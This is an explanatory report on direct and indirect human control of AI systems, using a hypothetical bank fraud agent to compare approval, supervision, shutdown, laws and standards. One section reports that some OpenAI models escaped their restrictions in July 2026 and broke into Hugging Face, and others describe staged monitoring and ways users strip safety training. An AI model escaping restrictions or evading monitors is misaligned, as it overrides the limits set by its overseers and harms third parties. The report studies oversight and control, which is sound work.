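# Direct and indirect control of AI systems

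## What it means to control an AI system

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to start, constrain or end what the system does. People can exercise it directly or indirectly. Direct control means approving, overriding, slowing or stopping a particular system or decision while the system is running. Indirect control means using design requirements, laws, standards, incentives and norms to shape which systems get built and how organisations use them. Arguably the first official reference to human control came in 2012, when the US Department of Defense issued a policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). Human control has since become an issue for driverless cars and general-purpose AI as well.

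*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) takes its basic definition of control from a study of company directors, which quotes Edward Herman's 1981 description of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Because control is a capacity, a person can hold it without using it. A factory supervisor who could stop a machine but has never had a reason to still controls it. Someone who watches a screen but cannot intervene only observes. A stop button that takes effect after the damage gives no control over that damage.

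Usually one organisation, the developer, builds an AI system and another, the deployer, puts it to use. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, makes nearly the same distinction. Under the Act, a "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on other software or on the world. EU law does not define agents separately, but the European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions broad enough to cover them. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and developers often build agents around such models.

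For example, a bank might buy an AI agent from a software company, making the company the developer and the bank the deployer. The agent reads payments as they arrive, compares them with each customer's history, and freezes any account whose activity resembles fraud. This protects customers' savings from thieves, but if the agent mistakes honest activity for fraud, the customer may be unable to pay the rent.

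An employee on the bank's fraud team controls the agent directly by cancelling a freeze or halting the agent altogether. Others control it indirectly. Lawmakers give customers a right to compensation for wrongful freezes, and a standards body publishes a method for testing fraud software. The public authority that supervises banks fines this bank for locking out too many innocent customers. The bank's managers write a policy on when the agent may freeze an account without approval. None of these others decides on a particular freeze, but they all influence how many accounts the agent freezes and whose.

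### The feedback loop

Engineers describe control as a loop. The University of Illinois' *Introduction to Control* lists three steps: measure the system's behaviour, compare it with the desired behaviour, and act on the difference. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) include a step between the comparison and the action, in which the controller calculates a correction from a model of how the system will respond.

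Their simplest example is the thermostat. It measures the temperature in a building, compares it with the chosen setting, and turns the heating on or off. Heating systems and sensors lag, so a good thermostat switches the heater off slightly before the room reaches the setting. Otherwise, the room would swing between too hot and too cold.

The bank employee completes the same loop in a few minutes. She sees a freeze, reads the payment history, compares the case with the bank's goal of stopping thieves and leaving honest customers alone, and lets the freeze stand or cancels it. Regulators do it over months or years. *Algorithmic Regulation* (Andrews, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2017) lists the parts of a regulatory control system as standard-setting, information-gathering and behaviour-modification, which closely match the engineer's goal, measurement and action. For the bank, the goal comes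 from the law on wrongful freezes, the measurement comes from customer complaints and the bank's records, and the action is the fine.

The loop fails if any part is missing. If the supervisor never collects figures on wrongful freezes, for example, nothing connects the goal to the penalty. Engineers call this an open loop because no information about the result returns to the controller.

Delay causes a different problem, because a sensible correction can arrive after conditions have changed. Åström and Murray warn that badly applied feedback can make a system oscillate or even run away. Suppose that after a wave of thefts the supervisor fines the bank for missing fraud, and the bank makes the agent quicker to freeze. Six months later, complaints about wrongful freezes bring a second fine, and the bank makes it slower to freeze just as a new kind of fraud is spreading.

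The controller must also know the system well enough to correct it. Manheim and Homewood, drawing on early control theory, note that controllability depends on a known system and sufficient feedback. A car's fuel-injection pump meets both conditions. Its engineers can specify every limit that matters and let it run far faster than anyone could watch. Manheim and Homewood argue that designers cannot build controls that reliably limit a system's failures when the context changes or nobody has set limits on what the system may do. An agent that reads customers' messages and works through other software is much closer to that case than to the pump.

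### Direct and indirect control

Direct control takes two main forms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides or approves, so the agent proposes a freeze and waits for the employee to confirm it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it, so the agent freezes the account and the employee can lift the freeze. If a thief's transfer clears in seconds and approval takes ten minutes, a human in the loop protects customers from wrongful freezes but lets some thefts through.

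Firlej and Taeihagh developed the terms "direct" and "indirect" control by studying American rules on autonomous weapons and driverless cars. Debate in both fields had become stuck on what "autonomy" means, so they proposed looking at what people do. Direct control concerns how far the system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. Indirect control in their sense is control by design. It concerns how far people can trust the system's performance, and it rests on design and testing before use. A wider sense of indirect control, which is more useful for the bank, also includes the laws, standards and norms that lead a developer to build in the limits. Authors disagree about where the boundary lies.

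Hood and Scott (2000), in *Regulating Government in a ‘Managerial’ Age*, distinguish managers from regulators by the kind of instruction each can give. A manager can issue orders for the day and move staff around at will. A regulator works at arm's length from the organisation, issues general rules, leaves the detailed action to others, and then checks for deviations and tries to correct them. Hood and Scott were writing about bodies that oversee government departments, but the distinction applies here too. The head of the fraud team who tells an employee to release a particular customer's account exercises direct control through another person. When the same manager writes a general policy for all future account freezes, the control is indirect, even though the manager and the employee work in the same office.

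An automatic stop halts a system without a human decision once the system crosses a preset limit, so it is not direct control, though it can look like it. For example, the developer might program the bank's agent to shut itself down if it freezes more than 500 accounts in an hour. The developer chooses the limit beforehand, and nobody intervenes when the agent halts. The University of York says that people who rely on a system to turn itself off need sufficient confidence, before it starts, that it will do so. York also separates systems that people can switch off without undesirable consequences from those that must keep running for some time to remain safe or legal. The bank's agent doesn't fit neatly into either group, since halting it ends the wrongful freezes but leaves every account open to fraud until someone finds a substitute.

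### Laws, standards and norms

A law is a binding rule made by a public authority, and courts or regulators can punish those who break it. A standard is a detailed specification agreed by a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Firlej and Taeihagh describe standards as consensus-driven guidelines that are less constraining than rules. A company can usually ignore a standard unless a law or a contract refers to it. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. Reputation, employment, contracts and professional bodies uphold it, with or without help from the law.

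Norms, standards and laws can require much the same thing, but they differ in who backs the requirement. Fraud staff across the industry might share a norm of phoning a customer before freezing an account that receives a salary. An employee who skips the call risks a reprimand and the low opinion of colleagues. The bank's written policy gives the norm firmer backing through the employment contract. A standards body could turn the norm into a specification that sets a required number of call attempts and a way to test whether the software makes them. If lawmakers then provide that a bank meeting the standard has met its legal duty, the standard gains much of the force of law, even though mostly engineers and industry representatives settled its details.

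Standards also define terms, but in AI this work has lagged. Firlej and Taeihagh observed in 2020 that new AI standards kept appearing before the standards bodies had agreed on key definitions, so different standards might not be compatible.

In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) collected 2,733 posts and comments from two Reddit forums that became active at the end of January 2026. One was for people running OpenClaw, a framework for hosting one's own agents, and the other was for discussing Moltbook, a social network where agents post and people mostly watch. "Human control" was a common theme in both, but with different meanings. OpenClaw users talked about permissions, limits on what an agent may execute, and ways to undo its actions. People on the Moltbook forum were concerned with trust and who is responsible for what an agent posts. The sample covers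 about a week, and a single analyst sorted the topics into themes. In the pooled statistics, 79 per cent of the Moltbook discussion falls under reliability, so these statistics are better evidence that the two forums differed than of what their users meant by control.

Indirect control can also work through means other than laws and norms. *Controlling the new media* (Murray and Scott, 2002) describes four means of control: hierarchy, competition, community and design. It counts fifteen pure and hybrid forms, since each of the four can be used alone or in any combination with the others. At the bank, the law and the supervisor's fine belong to hierarchy, and the habit of telephoning first belongs to community. Customers who move to another bank because they are tired of wrongful freezes exert control through competition, and a developer who does not give the agent technical permission to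 freeze certain accounts exerts control through design.

### Knowledge, speed and reach

Manheim and Homewood argue that control needs either limits set in advance or a person's immediate judgment about what to allow. To make that judgment, the employee needs the facts of one case, for instance that the customer rang yesterday to say she would be abroad. A lawmaker setting limits will never learn that, and needs to know how often banks freeze the wrong accounts and what happens to the people affected. The table gives rough, illustrative values for the bank.

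| Means of control | What the people using it must know | Time to take effect | Cases it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee cancels a freeze | The facts about one customer | Minutes | One |
| Employee halts the agent | That many freezes are going wrong | Seconds after the decision | All later cases, real fraud included |
| Bank's policy | The pattern of the agent's errors | Days or weeks | All later freezes at the bank |
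| Supervisor's fine | The bank's past record | Months after the harm | The bank's later conduct, and perhaps that of its rivals |
| Testing standard | How fraud software fails and how to measure it | Years to agree | Every product tested against it |
| Law on wrongful freezes | The harm across the industry | Years to pass | Every bank in the country |

An example with invented numbers shows why reach matters. Suppose the agent freezes 600 accounts a day and 12 of those freezes, or 2 per cent, hit innocent customers. A careful review takes ten minutes, so one employee working eight hours can review 48 freezes. Reviewing all 600 would take 100 hours a day, or 13 employees. A bank that pays for only one reviewer, and assigns her cases at random, should expect her to find about one of the 12 errors. If the agent's workload grows tenfold, full review requires 125 people.

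Now suppose the managers forbid the agent to freeze salary accounts without approval, and this prevents half of the errors. Six customers a day keep access to their money without anyone reading their files, and that number grows with the workload. The policy doesn't help the other six, and thieves who learn of it will prefer salary accounts. A customer whose rent is due this afternoon still needs help from someone with authority over the individual case.

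How long a control takes to set up is easily confused with how fast it acts once in place. A law may take years to pass, and a developer may need months to build the resulting limit into the software, but the limit then operates as fast as the agent does. An employee can start today but handles every case at a human pace. How much that slower pace matters depends on whether the bank can undo the mistake. Manheim and Homewood point out that banks sometimes catch fraud as it happens and sometimes later, in time to reverse the transaction. Staff can lift an account freeze just as easily, but they cannot undo an eviction notice that may have followed from it.

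### Why the question matters now

AI agents act faster than people can follow, and organisations are using them in growing numbers. Speed is only part of the difficulty. Manheim and Homewood give the example of language models that change the code of complex software. Engineers can test the result, but they gain little by watching the changes live, because even a program's own developers often do not understand what a change will affect. A person supervising such work may therefore have no way of telling when to stop the system.

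Lawmakers are nevertheless deciding who must be able to stop these systems. The AI Act sets requirements for human oversight, and some bills would go further by making developers keep a shutdown capability, the technical means to halt a system or cut off access to it. Manheim and Homewood object that the Act assumes oversight is effective and does not clearly define what it requires, so standards bodies must decide what counts as meaningful oversight. For the hypothetical bank, lawmakers could place the duty on the employee at the screen, the bank's managers, or the software company, which could shut off its agent at every bank at once. The employee knows the most about any single customer, but only the software company is likely to notice the same fault at several banks.

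## Where the line between direct and indirect control falls

If the software company finds a fault in its fraud agent and cuts off access at every bank, a person has decided to stop a running system, which looks like direct control. If the banking supervisor finds the fault and orders the banks to stop using the agent, the freezes also end, but the supervisor has acted on the banks rather than the software. Researchers disagree on how to classify such cases, mostly because they use the categories for different purposes.

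### What the classifications are for

Firlej and Taeihagh ask who operates the system and who steps in when something goes wrong. With a human in the loop, a person does both. Their example is someone driving a car, which is more hands-on than an employee confirming freezes. Elsewhere, though, they use "in the loop" for weapons that fire only on a human command. Remote control also counts as direct. An operator who flies a drone from the ground for the whole mission is in the loop, while one who takes over a driverless car only when it needs help is on the loop.

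Firlej and Taeihagh's indirect category covers two aspects of design. The first is the machine's reliability and predictability, which developers establish by testing. If the machine malfunctions, either a person or the machine may step in. The second is a built-in "ethical code" for situations such as an unavoidable crash, when nobody steps in. They still regard this as human control, because people deliberately chose the moral guidance beforehand.

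The categories are meant to help standards bodies decide which standards to write. Indirect control calls for procedures to measure, test and certify machines. Direct control calls for rules on operators' qualifications, a specification for the override function, and reliable communications. For the bank's agent, one standard might specify how to measure the rate of wrongful freezes, and another might specify how the cancel button works and what training the employee needs.

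Manheim and Homewood are more concerned with laws that demand "human oversight" without explaining it, so they separate oversight from control. In their scheme, control is operational. It happens before or during use and aims to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance. It detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid them. The limit a developer programs into the bank's agent and the employee's approval of a freeze are therefore both control, even though only the approval is direct. A fine from the supervisor is oversight, and so is a customer's appeal to a human reviewer, even if the reviewer reverses that one decision.

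Manheim and Homewood do not distinguish oversight from control by timing alone. They class red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to expose its weaknesses, as oversight even though it often happens before release, because finding a weakness does not remove it. Someone still has to apply a control, such as a new limit. They also class an alarm for unusual activity as oversight, and whatever a person then does to the system as control.

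Manheim and Homewood also show that the answer can depend on where one draws the system's boundary. In their example, an automated production line makes goods and a quality inspector rejects the bad ones. If the line and the inspection are treated as separate systems, the inspector oversees the line and repairs its mistakes afterwards. If they are treated as one system, the inspector is a human in the loop, and the same rejection is control. The bank could describe its fraud team either way. Manheim and Homewood leave the choice to management but point out that it can affect how a firm runs the system.

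Part of their scheme comes from a 2021 framework for autonomous weapons, a grid with three layers on one axis and the periods before, during and after use on the other. The technical layer is the machine, the socio-technical layer is people working with the machine, and the governance layer is the institutions that supervise them. The bank's controls would fill the grid roughly as follows.

| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
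|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Lawmakers pass a law on wrongful freezes | The supervisor follows the bank's figures as they come in | The supervisor fines the bank |
| Socio-technical | Managers decide which freezes need approval | The employee cancels a freeze | Staff review last month's freezes |
| Technical | The developer limits the agent's permissions | The agent halts after 500 freezes in an hour | Engineers read the logs to find the fault |

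Manheim and Homewood's "control" covers four of the nine cells, the technical and socio-technical ones before and during use, and oversight covers the other five. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, concentrate on the centre cell, where operators and the system interact during use. They observe that the original grid had no named mechanism for governance during use and suggest that continuous auditing could now fill the gap. Someone designing a set of controls can use empty cells to find when nobody is watching the system.

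A hospital assigning oversight duties might prefer the scheme in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026). Its main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report on one patient carries out real-time oversight. A designer who notices that the tool is getting worse over many scans, and retrains it, carries out systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require retraining carries out compliance oversight. The radiologist may both use the tool and oversee it in real time, and may also tell the designers about a pattern of errors.

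These layers are defined by people's jobs more than by when they act. Gaube and colleagues define compliance oversight as real-time monitoring too, although a hospital officer who works from patients' reports would normally act after the event. The focus on jobs helped when they applied the scheme to a hiring system with two official overseers, because writing down their roles revealed a risk that neither would feel responsible.

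### Two meanings of "indirect"

The word "indirect" covers both limits in the machine and rules for the people around it. Firlej and Taeihagh define indirect control as control by design, but their list of design requirements for driverless cars is broader. It includes crash-notification technology and a data recorder, which are parts of the car. It also includes a permit to operate and a driver's licence, which a public authority grants to a company or a person and can take away without changing anything inside the car.

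Direct and indirect control fail in different ways. If the developer never gives the bank's agent technical permission to freeze salary accounts, the agent cannot freeze them unless someone finds a way around the limit. Manheim and Homewood describe two such ways for language models. A user can replace the instructions that keep a model from giving certain answers, or can fine-tune the model (train it further) until the safety training no longer works. If a law forbids freezing salary accounts but the agent still has technical permission, control can fail without anyone bypassing a limit. The agent will keep freezing accounts for as long as the bank misreads the law, ignores it or delays complying.

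In practice, direct and indirect control often form a chain. Lawmakers forbid the freezes, the bank asks its supplier for a change, and the developer removes the permission. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) analyse such chains in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, using a method from safety engineering. The method treats an organisation and its machines as one structure of controllers, each of which must keep something else within safe limits. Direct control of an AI system is at the bottom, with management, regulators and the law above it. How indirect a control is then depends on how many levels separate it from the machine.

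The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, uses an even longer scale. It starts with the control that a person or machine has over its own behaviour. The second kind of control emerges when many people deal with one another, for example through prices, languages and institutions. The last is public policy, which is meant to change the results of the first two. The group calls it "very indirect". On this scale, customers who leave the bank over wrongful freezes are part of a system that controls the agent, although no single customer controls it and most may never have heard of the agent.

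### Four tests

These schemes mix four questions, which are easier to use separately:

- Timing: does the act happen while the system is running, or before or after?
- Target: does the act change what the system does, or does it change what the people responsible must do?
- Scope: does the act concern one case or a whole class of cases?
- Decision: does a person decide at that moment what should happen?

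When an employee cancels one customer's freeze, her control is direct on all four questions. She acts while the agent is running, changes the result herself, deals with one case, and makes the decision there and then. A law on wrongful freezes is indirect on all four, because lawmakers pass it in advance, it binds banks and covers every customer, and nobody in the legislature considers any particular freeze.

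The schemes differ mainly in which question comes first. Firlej and Taeihagh care most about whether a person can decide. The columns of the weapons grid are based on timing. Barrett and colleagues' hierarchy depends on the target at each level, and scope explains most of the difference between the radiologist and the designer in Gaube and colleagues. The order of the questions does not matter for simple cases, but it matters a good deal for the five below.

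| Act | Timing | Target | Scope | Does a person decide then? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic stop | During use, at a limit from before | The system | One system and its later cases | No |
| Remote operator takes over a car | During use | The system | One car | Yes |
| Rules trained into a model | Mostly before use | The system | Every use of the model | No |
| Product recall | During use, after a fault appears | The seller and owners, or the product itself | Every affected product | Yes, for the whole group |
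| Suspended licence | During use | The company | All the company's operations under the licence | Yes, for the whole company |

### Applying the tests to borderline cases

An automatic stop has the same timing and target as an employee pressing a stop button, since both halt the agent while it is running, but the developer decides in advance when the automatic stop will trigger. If the bank's agent reaches its limit of 500 freezes in an hour because criminals have stolen the details of thousands of customers, it stops protecting accounts just when customers need it most, because the developer chose the limit without knowing about the theft. An employee could have looked at the cases and let the agent continue. But she might also have been away during a real malfunction, when the automatic stop would have worked.

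Published schemes classify automatic stops differently. Firlej and Taeihagh allow for the machine itself to intervene under control by design, so an automatic stop is indirect control in their scheme. Manheim and Homewood count programmed limits as control. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as "deliberate human activity", so an automatic stop alone cannot be human oversight, although they accept that automatic warnings can help a human overseer.

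A remote operator who takes over a car has direct control by every test. But she relies on a connection that engineers have already built, and she loses control if it drops. That is why Firlej and Taeihagh describe California's remote-operator rule as a mix of manual and design control. The operator acts on a car while it is moving, whereas the rule requiring an operator applies to the manufacturer, which must provide two-way communication and explain how it will monitor its cars.

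Rules trained into a model are the opposite of the remote operator in most respects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. The training may use thousands of human judgments, but none concerns the request a user types a year later. Manheim and Homewood treat the result as control established before use. They say that if a user later trains the safety behaviour away, the control has failed or been bypassed, which is different from never having had one.

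The timing of such rules is less clear than it used to be. Tsamados and colleagues point out that people interact with foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, mainly by writing instructions during use. Users also fine-tune these models and suppliers keep updating them, so the periods before and during use become harder to separate. Suppose the bank's agent takes written instructions, and the employee tells it not to freeze any salary accounts this afternoon because the payroll system is sending odd data. This is direct control, because she is acting on a running system in response to what she sees. If the developer puts the same sentence into the agent's permanent instructions before delivery, it is control by design. The agent may behave in exactly the same way this afternoon, but without anyone having looked at the situation.

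Whether a product recall is direct or indirect control depends on who carries it out. For a physical product, a regulator or manufacturer usually announces the fault, and owners then have to bring the product in or stop using it. The recall works through the owners, and the announcement may take months to reach them all. A developer that runs an AI agent on its own computers can withdraw the faulty version from every customer in one step. This is mostly direct control, because a person decides to stop systems while they are running, and only the scope suggests indirect control.

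Scope is a weak reason to call the withdrawal indirect, though. The employee who halts the agent at one bank is plainly using direct control, even though she also affects every later case, including real fraud. The developer's withdrawal has a wider reach but works the same way. Scope is a good guide to the harm a control can prevent, or cause if the person using it is wrong, but it doesn't show whether someone is acting on the system.

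Unlike the developer's withdrawal, a licence suspension targets the company as a whole. When an authority suspends a company's licence to run driverless cars, the cars can still drive. They stop because the company obeys, or because it fears what will happen if it doesn't. The authority need not know where any car is when it suspends the licence. If some cars are carrying passengers on a motorway, the company's staff have to work out how to stop them safely.

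A similar decision can look more direct when it comes from inside the organisation. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, the clinical lead at a hospital suspends the scan-reading tool for the conditions where it has been making mistakes. She may never touch the software, but she has authority over the people who use it, and her decision concerns a particular tool already in use. Her position is similar to that of the bank manager who tells an employee to release a particular account. The licensing authority is outside the company, and someone inside must still turn its order into instructions for staff.

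### A difference of kind or of degree

Three of the four questions clearly allow for degrees. An act can come a second or a year before the harm, there can be one person or a dozen between the decision and the machine, and the decision can affect one customer or a whole country. The remaining question, whether a person decides at that moment, comes closest to a difference of kind, because someone either considers this freeze or doesn't.

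Even so, the line is blurred. Firlej and Taeihagh compare two weapons that choose their own targets after a person has set the general terms. Nobody can override Weapon A once it has started, while a person can override Weapon B but has very little time to do so. They ask whether a human really controls Weapon B. The same doubt would arise if the bank delayed each freeze so that the employee could cancel it first. With ten minutes she could read the file, but with two seconds she could only guess, and it would be hard to say exactly where between the two she stops making a decision.

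*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that control in general is not all or nothing. It depends on who has it and at what level, so one group can be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. The paper also reports the view that control can be robust or unrobust as well as direct or indirect. Direct control is therefore not necessarily strong. The employee with two seconds has direct control that hardly works, while the missing permission to freeze salary accounts is a form of indirect control that may hold for years.

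A more basic objection is that the moment of decision gets too much attention. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) adopt two conditions from earlier philosophical work. The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons that matter to the relevant people. They compare it to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature and not with the humidity. The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or interacts with the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. Neither condition requires anyone to intervene at a particular moment. A well-designed agent that freezes fewer accounts when its mistakes would leave people homeless could meet both, even when no one on the fraud team is awake. If nobody understands the agent, having an employee approve every freeze does not put it under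 meaningful control.

The objection is a good one against anyone who thinks a person at a screen is enough. It doesn't remove the line between direct and indirect control, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues are asking a different question, which is when people can fairly bear moral responsibility for what a system does. A bank also needs to know who can release a customer's money before the rent is due, and that depends on whether anyone can act now.

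Chin and colleagues place even less emphasis on directing the machine. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling an AI system. By this definition, the customer whose rent is due is in control if she can reliably pay it. She doesn't need to give the agent orders herself, but someone at the bank must be able to.

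In the rest of this report, control is direct when the person who decides acts on the running system herself or through someone in the same organisation who carries out her order. Indirect control includes limits in the machine and rules or incentives for people. The distinction depends on timing, target and who or what makes the decision, but not on scope. Where these criteria conflict, as with the automatic stop, control is direct only if a person makes the decision.

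The labels apply to acts, not devices. Installing a stop button is indirect control, and pressing it is direct. An automatic stop and rules trained into a model are control by design, so they are indirect. An engineer who restarts the agent after an automatic stop, however, is using direct control. The remote operator uses direct control when taking over, but the law that requires a remote operator is indirect control. The software company is using direct control when it cuts off its agent, even if it does so at every bank. The supervisor's order to the banks is indirect, like suspending a licence, because the agent keeps freezing accounts until someone at each bank switches it off.

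## Approving, supervising and stopping a running system

A bank employee who wants to keep the agent from locking out honest customers can approve each account freeze before it happens, watch the agent and override its mistakes, or halt some or all of its work. Approval gives her the most influence over a single case but takes the most time. A halt takes only a moment, but it affects customers whose files she has never opened.

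### Approval before an action

With a human in the loop, an agent that judges a payment to be likely fraud proposes freezing the account, gives its reasons and waits. An employee reads the proposal and the customer's history, then approves or refuses the freeze. The agent should get the technical permission to freeze the account only after she approves. If it already has that permission and has merely been told to ask first, the safeguard works only as long as the agent follows that instruction.

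The bank must also decide what happens when nobody answers. If unanswered proposals lapse, a thief can empty an account while the employee is at lunch. If they take effect after ten minutes, the agent in effect has a human on the loop, and most freezes will go through unread on a busy afternoon. OpenAI chose a cautious default for alerts about its own models. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive a highest-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't.

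Approval soon takes more time than staff have. Suppose the bank requires it only for salary accounts, which make up 300 of the agent's 600 freezes a day, and allows two minutes for each instead of the ten that a careful review takes. Reviewing the 300 proposals still takes ten hours. The employee can review 240 in an eight-hour day, so the backlog grows by 60 a day. After five days it reaches 300, and a new proposal waits more than a working day for an answer. By then the thief has gone. To keep up alone, she would have to decide each case in 96 seconds without a break.

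*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper is about AI systems that help develop other AI systems, but its reasoning also fits the bank. Faster agents produce more work to check, and a company that relies on them may employ fewer people who understand that work. Chan and colleagues say agents can also narrow the gap by taking over routine tasks, which leaves people more time for checking, and by producing detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's. However, a company may use the time it saves to make its models more capable, which creates yet more to check.

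An employee with 96 seconds per case may start approving cases without reading them. Manheim and Homewood warn that some systems include a person only to meet a formal requirement and are not designed to use that person's judgment. They cite Koulu's 2020 warning that human approval can become an "empty procedural shell".

Careful approval can still miss a problem spread over many actions. Many safety controls block a forbidden action or ask the user to approve a sensitive one, but OpenAI notes that a model working by itself for hours, days or even weeks can take a series of acceptable actions that add up to something the user never wanted. For example, the bank's agent might ask on Monday to delete an old phone number from a customer's file, on Tuesday to freeze her account, and on Wednesday to close her complaint because the bank has no way to reach her. A different employee could reasonably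 approve each request, and the customer would be left with a frozen account and a closed complaint.

One answer is to approve larger pieces of work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, each document would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. Reviewing a whole run takes far less time than reviewing every action in it, but a reviewer's mistake then affects the whole run.

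### Supervision with override

With a human on the loop, the agent freezes accounts immediately, and the employee looks for mistakes. When she finds one, she has the options that Gaube and colleagues list: correcting the output, halting the process, flagging the case, passing the decision to someone else, and retraining or redesigning the system.

They also distinguish three increasingly demanding results that an organisation might want from supervision. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, so she must already know what is going on. Error detection requires her to notice the system's mistakes and decide whether to override them. Synergy requires her to override the wrong decisions and keep the right ones so reliably that she and the system together do better than either would alone. An employee could be excellent at handover,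 because a crashed agent is easy to notice, but poor at finding 12 wrongful freezes among 600.

Few people could watch a running system constantly, so supervision often depends on alerts. OpenAI monitors its most capable models in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and how the whole sequence fits together. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. It estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, though the figure varies widely.

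Monitoring in stages saves people's attention, but they never hear about anything the detectors miss. The bank would have the same problem if it alerted its employee only to freezes on accounts with unusual histories. She would not learn of a wrongful freeze on an ordinary account until the customer complained.

### From slowing down to shutting down

A halt need not stop everything. The employee can choose among several degrees of halt if the developer has built them into the agent.

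| Halt | At the bank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle | The agent may freeze at most 20 accounts an hour | Some wrongful freezes continue, and some thefts get through |
| Disable a function | The agent can no longer freeze salary accounts | Thieves who find out will prefer salary accounts |
| Suspend | The agent stops but keeps its unfinished work | Accounts have no protection in the meantime |
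| Return to an earlier version | Last month's agent takes over | The earlier version's faults come back |
| Shut down | The agent stops and loses its access to accounts | The bank needs a substitute |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, offers similar choices in its Inspect testing software. According to AISI's *Control Channel*, a guide to the software's commands, a user can "drain" a task, which lets the tests in progress finish but starts no new ones. Pausing a task also prevents new tests from starting, and the user can choose to hold the ones in progress as well. The user can resume the task later, cancel it, or change how many tests run at once.

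The difference between draining and holding matters whenever a job has several steps. Suppose the bank's agent freezes an account, texts the customer and then opens a file for the fraud team. If the employee holds the agent after the freeze, the customer has a frozen account that nobody at the bank knows about. Draining the agent avoids this, but if the agent has chosen the wrong accounts, draining also lets it freeze more of them.

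OpenAI disabled particular functions in July 2026, after some of its models escaped their restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. It immediately paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked the suspended jobs one by one. Some resumed under new controls, while others needed further changes. This was slower than restarting everything at once, but it kept one unsafe job from holding up all the safe ones.

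Returning to an earlier version helps only if an update introduced the fault. If the agent is freezing salary accounts because the payroll system is sending odd data, last month's version may well do the same. The employee needs some idea of the cause before choosing this option, but she can suspend the agent without knowing why it is misbehaving.

Even a complete shutdown can be hard to carry out. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports experts' doubts about kill switches for large models. These models run in data centres around the world, and engineers build them to avoid any single point of failure, so a service keeps running when one centre loses power. This also makes the service harder to shut down deliberately, and the developer may not control every centre.

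### When stopping is itself dangerous

On an ordinary day, the bank's agent freezes about 25 accounts an hour and wrongly freezes one every two hours. Halting it for two hours would spare one innocent customer but leave about 49 accounts open to thieves. If a malfunction causes 2,000 wrongful freezes an hour, the same halt would spare 4,000 customers. To tell whether a halt will help, the employee needs to know how often the agent is wrongly freezing accounts and how many it is still protecting from thieves.

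The danger is greater when people cannot easily take over the work. A driverless car in fast traffic needs somewhere safe to stop, and a hospital that switches off a scan-reading tool at night needs a radiologist on duty. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, mention manual control and emergency procedures that put a system into a fail-safe mode, in which it does little harm. Such a mode has to be designed before the emergency. For the bank, it might let small transfers through and delay large ones until a person has checked them.

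People may also hesitate to stop a system when stopping it is disruptive. Sterz and colleagues distinguish a "pseudo-option", such as a stop button that doesn't work, from a real but unattractive option, such as stopping a whole production line. The bank employee with only an all-or-nothing button has a real option, but she may wait for more evidence if stopping the system unnecessarily would leave every account open to fraud. If she can suspend freezes on salary accounts alone, a mistake does less harm and she can act on weaker evidence.

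### What a person needs in order to intervene

Sterz and colleagues see reducing risk as the main purpose of human oversight. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions.

- Causal power: she can change what the system does, or at least change its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what her interventions would do.
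- Self-control: she can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to the interests of other people.

A person can have causal power over a system without a stop button. If software recommends which applicants a university should admit, it may be enough that staff can disregard a recommendation and report the problem to the supplier. But a bank employee who can click "object" on an account freeze has no causal power if nobody acts on objections.

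Partial epistemic access can be enough. The employee can know that a teacher's monthly salary is not fraud without understanding how the agent works internally. But if the screen shows only an account number and a fraud score, she lacks the facts she needs to disagree with the agent.

Self-control can also fail in less obvious ways. Sterz and colleagues describe someone who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Blaming her for inattention would be a mistake, because the job makes attention impossible. But having to act quickly does not necessarily remove self-control. In their view, a factory worker who presses the stop button a split second before a robot would have injured a colleague has made a real decision.

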